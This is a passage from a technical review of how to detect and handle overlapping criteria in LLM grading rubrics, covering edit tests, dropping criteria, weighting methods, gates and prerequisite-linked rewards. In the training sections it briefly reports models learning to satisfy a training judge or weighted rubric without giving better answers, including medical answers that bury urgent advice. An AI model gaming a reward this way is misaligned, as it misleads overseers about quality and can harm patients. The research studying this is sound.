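Correlations depend on which responses are in the sample. Editing a response can create a case the sample lacks, such as a tutoring reply with worse guidance but an equally clear next step. If people reliably notice a change in guidance but not in actionability, the two definitions are distinct. If an LLM judge still lowers both scores, much as GPT-3.5 gave lower grammar scores to text with factual contradictions, the problem is in the grading.

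*A Judge Should Know What Changed* argues that a judge should be tested both on edits that should change its verdict and on edits that should not. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit would do perfectly on the first kind, and one that never changes it would do perfectly on the second. For the same reason, testing whether criteria A and B are redundant requires edits that should lower the score only on A, edits that should lower it only on B, and edits that should affect neither.

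People should decide what each edit changed. If the LLM that made an edit also decides its effect, the test may only show whether two LLMs confuse the same criteria. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* required human agreement of at least 75% and used models from three families to write the edits, verify them and judge the results.

Failed edits can also show how two criteria are related. An editor can make a tutor's reply vaguer about where a mistake is while leaving it clear that there is one. It is almost impossible to make the reply vaguer about whether there is a mistake while leaving its location clear, which is a sign that meeting the criterion for locating a mistake requires meeting the one for saying that it exists.

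Edits can show that two criteria are able to diverge, but not how often they do in real replies.

### Dropping a criterion

The most direct test is to remove a criterion and count the decisions that change. Asthana and colleagues ran a similar test on the consulting reports. To be accepted, a report had to pass at least 80% of a set of automatic checks, average at least 2.5 over the five criteria and have no zeros. Among the reports that passed enough checks, the researchers found 12 that scored below 2 on exactly one criterion.

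The table compares these sole failures with two measures of overlap. The first column, calculated from the correlation table, is the share of each criterion's variation that a regression on the other four would explain. The second is Spearman's correlation between the criterion and acceptance.

| Criterion | Explained by the other four | Correlation with acceptance | Times it was the sole failure |
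|---|---|---|---|
| Execution precision | 65% | 0.55 | 5 |
| Data integrity | 58% | 0.49 | 4 |
| Format and deliverability | 51% | 0.35 | 3 |
| Analytical rigor | 58% | 0.47 | 0 |
| Relevance and focus | 53% | 0.34 | 0 |

Highly correlated criteria were not always redundant. Execution precision is the easiest criterion to predict from the others, yet it was most often the only one to fail. Data integrity, which has a correlation of 0.74 with execution precision, was the second most often. Dropping either one would have removed the only low score on four or five reports. Correlation with the final decision isn't a good guide to redundancy either, since analytical rigor tracks acceptance better than format does but was never the only criterion to fail.

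Twelve cases are too few to show that analytical rigor or relevance is redundant. Even if a criterion accounted for a fifth of all cases in which a response fails only one criterion, it would be absent from a sample of 12 such cases about 7% of the time.

The same consultant graded all five criteria of each report, so a halo effect may have hidden other lone failures by pulling the single low score up or the other scores down. The 12 lone failures show that the graders were not simply applying one overall impression to every criterion. But a careless mark can also produce a lone low score, and only a second grader could show how many of the 12 were real.

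Removing the only criterion a report fails also does not always change the decision. Asthana and colleagues write that removing execution, data integrity and format would have let in all 12 reports, but this doesn't follow from their acceptance rule. A report with a 1 for execution and a 2 for everything else would still be rejected if execution were removed, because its average would be only 2.0.

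The reverse can happen with criteria that were never the sole failure. A report with two 3s and three 2s averages 2.4 and is rejected. Dropping any criterion on which it scored 2, including analytical rigor, raises the average to 2.5 and gets it accepted. The researchers counted 13 reports that passed enough checks and had no score below 2 but missed the required average, and some of these may have averaged 2.4.

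The full test is to recalculate every decision without the criterion. Under this rule, dropping one criterion cannot turn an acceptance into a rejection. Scores are whole numbers, so an accepted report has at least 13 of 15 points. Removing one criterion takes away at most 3 points and leaves at least 10 of 12, which still meets the required average of 2.5. The test would therefore only find additional acceptances, and someone would need to read those reports to decide whether they should be accepted.

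A rule can also be worth keeping when it changes nothing in the sample. The ban on zeros applied to 57 of the 210 reports, and all 57 also failed another condition. Asthana and colleagues keep the ban to catch a report that is excellent except for one disastrous fault. This is reasonable for a criterion such as safety, where failures may be rare but serious.

### A trap with pass/fail criteria

With pass/fail criteria, a low correlation can hide complete dependence. Suppose that 90% of responses pass criterion A, 50% pass criterion B, and no response can pass B without passing A. Pearson's correlation for two pass/fail criteria is

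r = (share passing both − share passing A × share passing B) / √(A's pass rate × A's fail rate × B's pass rate × B's fail rate).

Suppose 90% of responses pass A, 50% pass B, and every response that passes B also passes A. Then 50% pass both, and the correlation is (0.50 − 0.45)/√(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33, the highest possible with these pass rates. The effective number of dimensions is 1.8 out of 2, so that measure also makes the criteria look almost separate.

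A table of conditional pass rates shows the dependence at once. For 100 responses, it would look like this:

| | Pass B | Fail B | Share passing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass A | 50 | 40 | 56% |
| Fail A | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Share passing A | 100% | 80% | |

If the criteria were independent, half of the ten responses that fail A would pass B. Here none do, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand samples. Designers should report such a table for every pair of pass/fail criteria that might be related. With real grades, the cell that is empty here may contain a few responses, and reading them can show whether the grader made a mistake or the requirement has exceptions.

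Whether A is redundant depends on how the scores are used. If a response must pass both criteria, A never matters, because every response that passes B also passes A. If the benchmark counts how many criteria each response passes, A separates the 40 responses that pass only A from the 10 that pass neither. A could also help with diagnosis, as with MRBench's criteria for identifying and locating a mistake.

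### A procedure for benchmark designers

No single method covers the criteria's definitions, how graders apply them and the decisions that result, but a rubric designer can combine methods and reserve the ones that take the most work for pairs of criteria that still look redundant.

1. Compare the definitions and formulas. Look for repeated wording, shared content and scores that include one another. This needs only the rubric and the scoring instructions, plus a text-similarity program if the list is long.

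2. Collect responses like those the benchmark will grade. Include several models of similar quality, and set aside complete failures for separate analysis. If dropping a criterion would change 1% of decisions, about 300 independent responses give a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

3. Have at least two graders score every criterion. They should work independently and score one criterion at a time. If the full set is too expensive, a random subset will do, but it must be large enough to give useful correlations.

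4. Tabulate the pairs. For graded scores, calculate response-level correlations, both overall and within each model. For pass/fail criteria, calculate conditional pass rates in both directions. One grader's scores are enough for this step.

5. Compare the criteria across graders. Calculate HTMT for each pair, using only correlations between different graders in the top of the ratio. This needs the double grading from step 3. If graders disagree about a criterion, improve its definition before judging whether it is redundant.

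6. Edit responses for the pairs that remain close. Write versions that lower only A, only B or neither, and have people confirm the effect without knowing which was intended. A few dozen originals per pair should be enough to reveal a large problem.

7. Drop each criterion in turn and recalculate the decisions. This needs the exact decision rule, whether that is a pass mark, a ranking or a choice of the best response. Compare the number of changes with the number caused by switching to the second grader's scores, and read the responses whose outcome changed.

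8. Drop or merge a criterion only if its removal changes no decision that matters and nobody needs its score for diagnosis. Check the choice on responses that played no part in steps 4 to 7, and repeat the check when the benchmark takes on new models or tasks.

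## How should overlapping criteria be combined into one score?

Adding up scores gives overlapping criteria more influence than their weights suggest. Take three criteria with equal weights, each with a variance of 1. Two of them have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent of both. The variance of the total is

(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) + 1 = 4.8.

The correlated pair contributes 3.8 of this, or 79%, though it has only 67% of the weight.

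Overlap can also make an average look more precise than it is. The mean of k criteria, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of r with the others, has a variance of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If five criteria each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.6, the variance of their mean is 3.4/5, or 0.68. If they were independent, it would be 0.20. The difference matters most when the variance is error. If a judge's general impression gives the five scores errors that correlate at 0.6, the standard error of their mean is √0.68, or 0.82. A developer who assumed independence would report 0.45, and a confidence interval little more than half as wide as it should be. Adding criteria would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would reduce the error only as much as 1.67 independent ones. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) cautions that averaging over criteria does not remove correlated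 judge errors from training rewards either.

If the correlation comes from true overlap, the larger variance reflects real differences between responses and there is no false precision, but the pair still has 79% of the influence.

### One act or two harms?

Suppose a tutor replies "24 × 10 = 240" and stops. The reply reveals the answer and leaves the student with nothing to do. Anyone who wants a total score must decide how much to penalize these two faults together. MRBench doesn't require that decision because it reports each criterion separately.

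The argument for one deduction is that the tutor made only one mistake. The only reason the reply isn't actionable is that it has already given the answer, so a second deduction would penalize the same mistake twice. It would also make this tutor score lower than one whose equally serious mistake breaks a single criterion.

The argument for two deductions is that the student suffers two harms, losing the chance to work out the answer and having no way to continue. The tutor could have avoided the second harm by adding "Now try 24 × 12". Many of GPT-4's replies caused one of these harms without the other.

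With two equally weighted criteria, three simple rules give these scores:

| Reply | Add the scores | Deduct for one fault at most | Require both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds the answer, gives a next step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reveals the answer, gives a next step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Withholds the answer, gives no next step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reveals the answer, gives no next step | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding the scores is the only method that rewards a tutor for following a revealed answer with a new question, so two deductions seem right here, though they needn't be equal. A designer could first score each of the four replies and then look for a rule that produces those scores, but sometimes no set of weights will. For example, lowering the weight of actionability would reduce the double deduction, but it would also reduce the deduction for a vague reply that withholds the answer.

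### What current guidance recommends

Current guidance favours deducting only once for each error. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* tells rubric writers that two criteria must not penalise the same error, and that each criterion must test one thing and contain all the information a judge needs. For *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) similarly required experts' criteria to be atomic, self-contained and mutually exclusive, and together to cover the whole ideal response. An LLM judge scores each criterion independently, and the scores are then averaged. The survey by Chen and colleagues includes "mutually independent units" in its definition of a rubric.

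It is feasible to write criteria that a judge can score independently, but much harder to ensure that no single error fails two of them. The rule that criteria should be self-contained can make this harder still. Patel and colleagues give "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" as a good criterion. If another criterion stated the correct area, a response with the wrong length would fail both for one error. The second criterion could instead give credit for correctly multiplying the lengths the response had found, as maths examiners do when they carry an error forward. The judge would then have to redo the calculation with the wrong numbers.

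### Repeated signs of one quality, or parts of it?

Whether overlap is a problem depends on what the criteria are for. Some criteria are several signs of the same quality, which psychologists call reflective measurement. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* gives the example of two blood markers that both rise with inflammation, so a doctor shouldn't count them as independent evidence. Correlation is useful here because signs that agree measure the shared quality more reliably. Dropping one sign makes the measurement less reliable but doesn't change what it measures.

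Other criteria together define quality, an arrangement called formative measurement. For example, pain and loss of mobility often occur together, but a patient with both is worse off than a patient with one, so leaving out either would change what counts as a good treatment. Choosing the weights for such criteria is a value judgement and can't be based on correlations.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, designed a training reward for repeated signs. They distinguish a criterion's points, which say how much it should count, from the evidence its verdict provides about quality. Their model gives each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones:

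chance of meeting the criterion = Φ(a(z − b)).

Here z is the quality of the response, and Φ uses a bell curve to turn the result into a probability. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts, given a mild starting assumption that quality is near average. Two responses with the same number of points can therefore receive different rewards.

The model assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known. Yazdani and colleagues found that quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the share that remained redundant after accounting for quality was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than expected by chance, so the model still gives near-duplicate criteria too much weight.

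Training one model with this reward instead of a weighted sum raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points. The differences for two other models were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each condition had only one training run. The approach is also risky for criteria that define quality. A warning about a dangerous drug interaction may be a poor indicator of a response's general quality, but it could matter more than everything else in the rubric.

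Many rubrics mix the two kinds of criteria. In MRBench, identifying and locating a mistake are partly signs that the tutor has understood it, while an encouraging tone is a separate part of good tutoring.

### Keeping scores apart or merging them

Reporting a separate score for each criterion, with no total, avoids choosing weights. Readers must then make the trade-offs themselves, which is easy if one model is at least as good as another on every criterion. Separate scores aren't enough when a training algorithm needs a single reward or a benchmark needs a single winner. Readers may also see two low scores as two weaknesses when one fault caused both, so it helps to report how often the failures occur together.

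Merging two criteria assumes that they test the same quality and that nobody needs to know which one a response failed. *CriterAlign* (2026) uses an LLM to check for redundancy. The LLM treats a new criterion as redundant if it has the same intent as an existing one, is a narrower or broader version of it, or has at least 70% of its meaning already covered, so that applying both would not materially change scores. This suits paraphrases such as "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity". The rule about narrower versions is riskier. It could lead an LLM to merge locating a mistake with identifying it, although tutors in MRBench often identified a mistake without fully locating it.

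Merging also changes the weights. In the example with three criteria, averaging the correlated pair and weighting the result equally with the third criterion cuts the pair's share of the variance from 79% to 49%. This is appropriate if the pair measured the same quality twice, but not if it measured two qualities that each deserved a third of the weight.

### Weighting by importance or correlation

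Importance weights assume that someone can judge how much each criterion matters. Gunjal and colleagues had an LLM label criteria as essential, important or optional, or as pitfalls to avoid. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead used an LLM to compare criteria two at a time. The LLM saw each pair in both orders, and a criterion counted as more important only if the LLM chose it both times. The more important criterion should then have a fixed multiple of the other's weight, and a standard calculation finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons.

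A question about longer opening hours illustrates the need for weights. One answer explains the benefits and drawbacks, while a less informative answer makes a recommendation that satisfies three overlapping criteria. If all the criteria have equal weight, the less informative answer scores higher.

Importance weights don't necessarily stop duplicate criteria from outweighing an essential one. Suppose the essential criterion is judged twice as important as each of three duplicates. It gets 40% of the weight, and the duplicates get 20% each, or 60% in total.

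Correlation weights address the overlap directly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* uses "whitening", which multiplies the inverse square root of the criteria's covariance matrix by a list of ones. The covariances come from responses without human labels. For the three criteria above, the methods give:

| Method | Weight of each criterion in the pair | Weight of the third | Pair's share of variance |
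|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 79% |
| Whitening | 30% | 41% | 67% |
| Merging the pair, then equal weights | 25% | 50% | 49% |

Whitening restores the pair's intended two-thirds share but doesn't treat the pair as one criterion, so the share stays at 67% even as the correlation approaches 1. Duplicates therefore have to be removed first, which the paper does with an LLM filter.

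Whitening assumes that no criterion dominates and that the correlations are meaningful. If a halo effect causes a correlation, whitening can reduce the weight of two distinct qualities. It also raises the weight of criteria that trade off against each other. Each criterion in a pair with a correlation of −0.5 would get 41% more weight than one in an uncorrelated pair, regardless of importance.

Both approaches have helped judges predict which of two responses people prefer. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation*, GPT-4o judged 70.0% of 350 difficult JudgeBench pairs correctly with equal weights, 72.4% with weights chosen by an LLM and 73.3% with whitening. Whitening's gain over equal weights amounts to only about 12 pairs. The gain was similar on a benchmark of about 10,000 human preferences, from 71.2% to 73.7%, and is much less likely to be due to chance.

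Yang, Pan and colleagues compared the methods on six benchmarks using the same criteria and verdicts. Equal weights averaged 73.0%. Asking an LLM for all the weights at once added 0.2 points, whitening added 1.7 and pairwise importance added 2.6. The 2.6-point gain may be inflated, because they chose the method's settings separately for each benchmark. They didn't test a method that accounts for both importance and correlation, though weights for one can't replace weights for the other.

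### Pass/fail gates

A weighted sum lets a response make up for one serious failure with several minor successes. A gate prevents this by requiring the response to meet certain criteria, as the consulting benchmark does with its ban on zeros. Failing two criteria in a gated group lowers the score by the same amount as failing one, so a fault that causes both failures is penalized only once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested gates in training models to answer medical questions. When the reward was a weighted sum, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria for whether the response gets the key decision right. Answers became four times as long and could bury urgent advice under unrequested detail. Shortening them by 42% did not restore the score on the physician-written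 criteria.

Grouping the same criteria so that those in each group had to be met together recovered a third of the loss. The full method also rewrote each group as one description and added a condition that would fail the group, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the case-specific ones, clearly better than summing the criteria but still far below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. Having the judge rate the original list as a whole recovered nearly 40% of the loss, about as much as the full method, so grouping isn't the only remedy. An LLM, not clinicians, did the scoring.

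A gate gives credit only when a response meets every criterion, so doing well on one can't make up for failing another. This depends heavily on accurate verdicts. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each of five criteria and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. Gates can also leave a model with little to learn from. If a gate has four criteria and the model meets three of them half the time each, independently, improving on the fourth raises the score in only one case out of eight.

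### Counting a criterion only if its prerequisite is met

Some criteria make sense only if another is met. Credit for using evidence should depend on the facts being right, for example, and a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should apply only when a response gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, built these links into the reward. An LLM judge estimates the probability p that a response meets a criterion. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted probability is

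p × (q + (1 − q) × λ),

where q is the probability that the prerequisite is met and λ is the share of credit kept if it isn't. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 when the criterion wouldn't apply at all. If a tutor has a 0.8 probability of locating a mistake but only 0.1 of identifying it, a strong link reduces the credit for location to 0.8 × 0.28, or 0.22.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.9 on 500 HealthBench cases when trained with this reward, compared with 56.7 when trained with a plain sum. It scored only 54.6 when a failed prerequisite removed all credit, probably because one wrong verdict could then cancel valid credit. With links between randomly chosen criteria, it scored 55.8, so the gain depended on getting the links right. Writing the conditions into the criteria and adding up the scores as usual recovered about half of the gain across three benchmarks.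 In a blind comparison, people preferred responses from the new method in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties.

The method was designed to stop undeserved credit, but it can make double penalties worse. A reply that fails to identify a mistake loses the points for identification and most of the points for location, which conflicts with the advice to penalise an error once. Leaving the dependent criterion out of the total avoids the second deduction, but a reply can then score higher by missing the mistake than by noticing it. Suppose location and guidance count only if the tutor identifies the mistake, while tone and coherence always count. A friendly, coherent reply that misses the mistake meets two of the three criteria that count, or 67%. If it identified the mistake but neither located it nor gave guidance, it would meet three of five, or 60%.

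### Did double counting change what models learned?

The direct test would be to train the same model on a rubric with and without added duplicates. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* comes close in one respect by comparing equal weights with whitening on the same kind of criteria. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, whitening raised Qwen3-4B's score from 81.3 to 82.8 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 68.6 to 71.1. In the training experiments by Yang, Pan and colleagues, whitening beat equal weights in 13 of 15 comparisons, and pairwise importance beat both in all 15. Correcting for overlap seems to change what models learn, but whitening changes every weight, so the gains can't all be attributed to duplicates. The ablations in *Rethinking Rubric Generation* vary the stopping rule and the source of sample responses but don't isolate the filter that removes redundant criteria.

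The training rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contained clear near-duplicates. One question asked about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, an injury to the elbow joint. One criterion required the response to specify that cases peak between 2 and 3 years, and another required the exact interval "2 to 3 years" in a separate sentence.

Researchers removed a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step so that a model couldn't rely on the same shortcut every time. Duplicate criteria make this less effective. If three copies of a criterion each have a 50% chance of being removed independently, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and removed whole groups at once, which raises that chance to 50%.

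A stronger judge than the one used in training then scored the models on new medical and scientific questions. Removing whole groups led to scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than removing single criteria did, across all three model sizes and both subjects. The share of criteria that only the training judge accepted also fell, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. This suggests that near-duplicates had been helping models learn to score well with the training judge without giving better answers.

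The size of the effect is uncertain because most conditions had only one run. The largest gain, 2.8 points, came from the one condition with two runs of each method. Removing groups scored 25.1 and 25.9, while removing single criteria scored 26.2 and 23.1. Averaging the runs reduces the gain to less than 1 point. Removing groups also removes more of the variation in reward, about 30% compared with 20%, and that alone may explain the gains. However, the one medical test is evidence against this explanation, because removing 60% of single criteria instead of 50% lowered the score. All six comparisons showed a gain from removing groups, so it is still likely that the duplicates did some harm, probably lowering scores by a point or two in these experiments.
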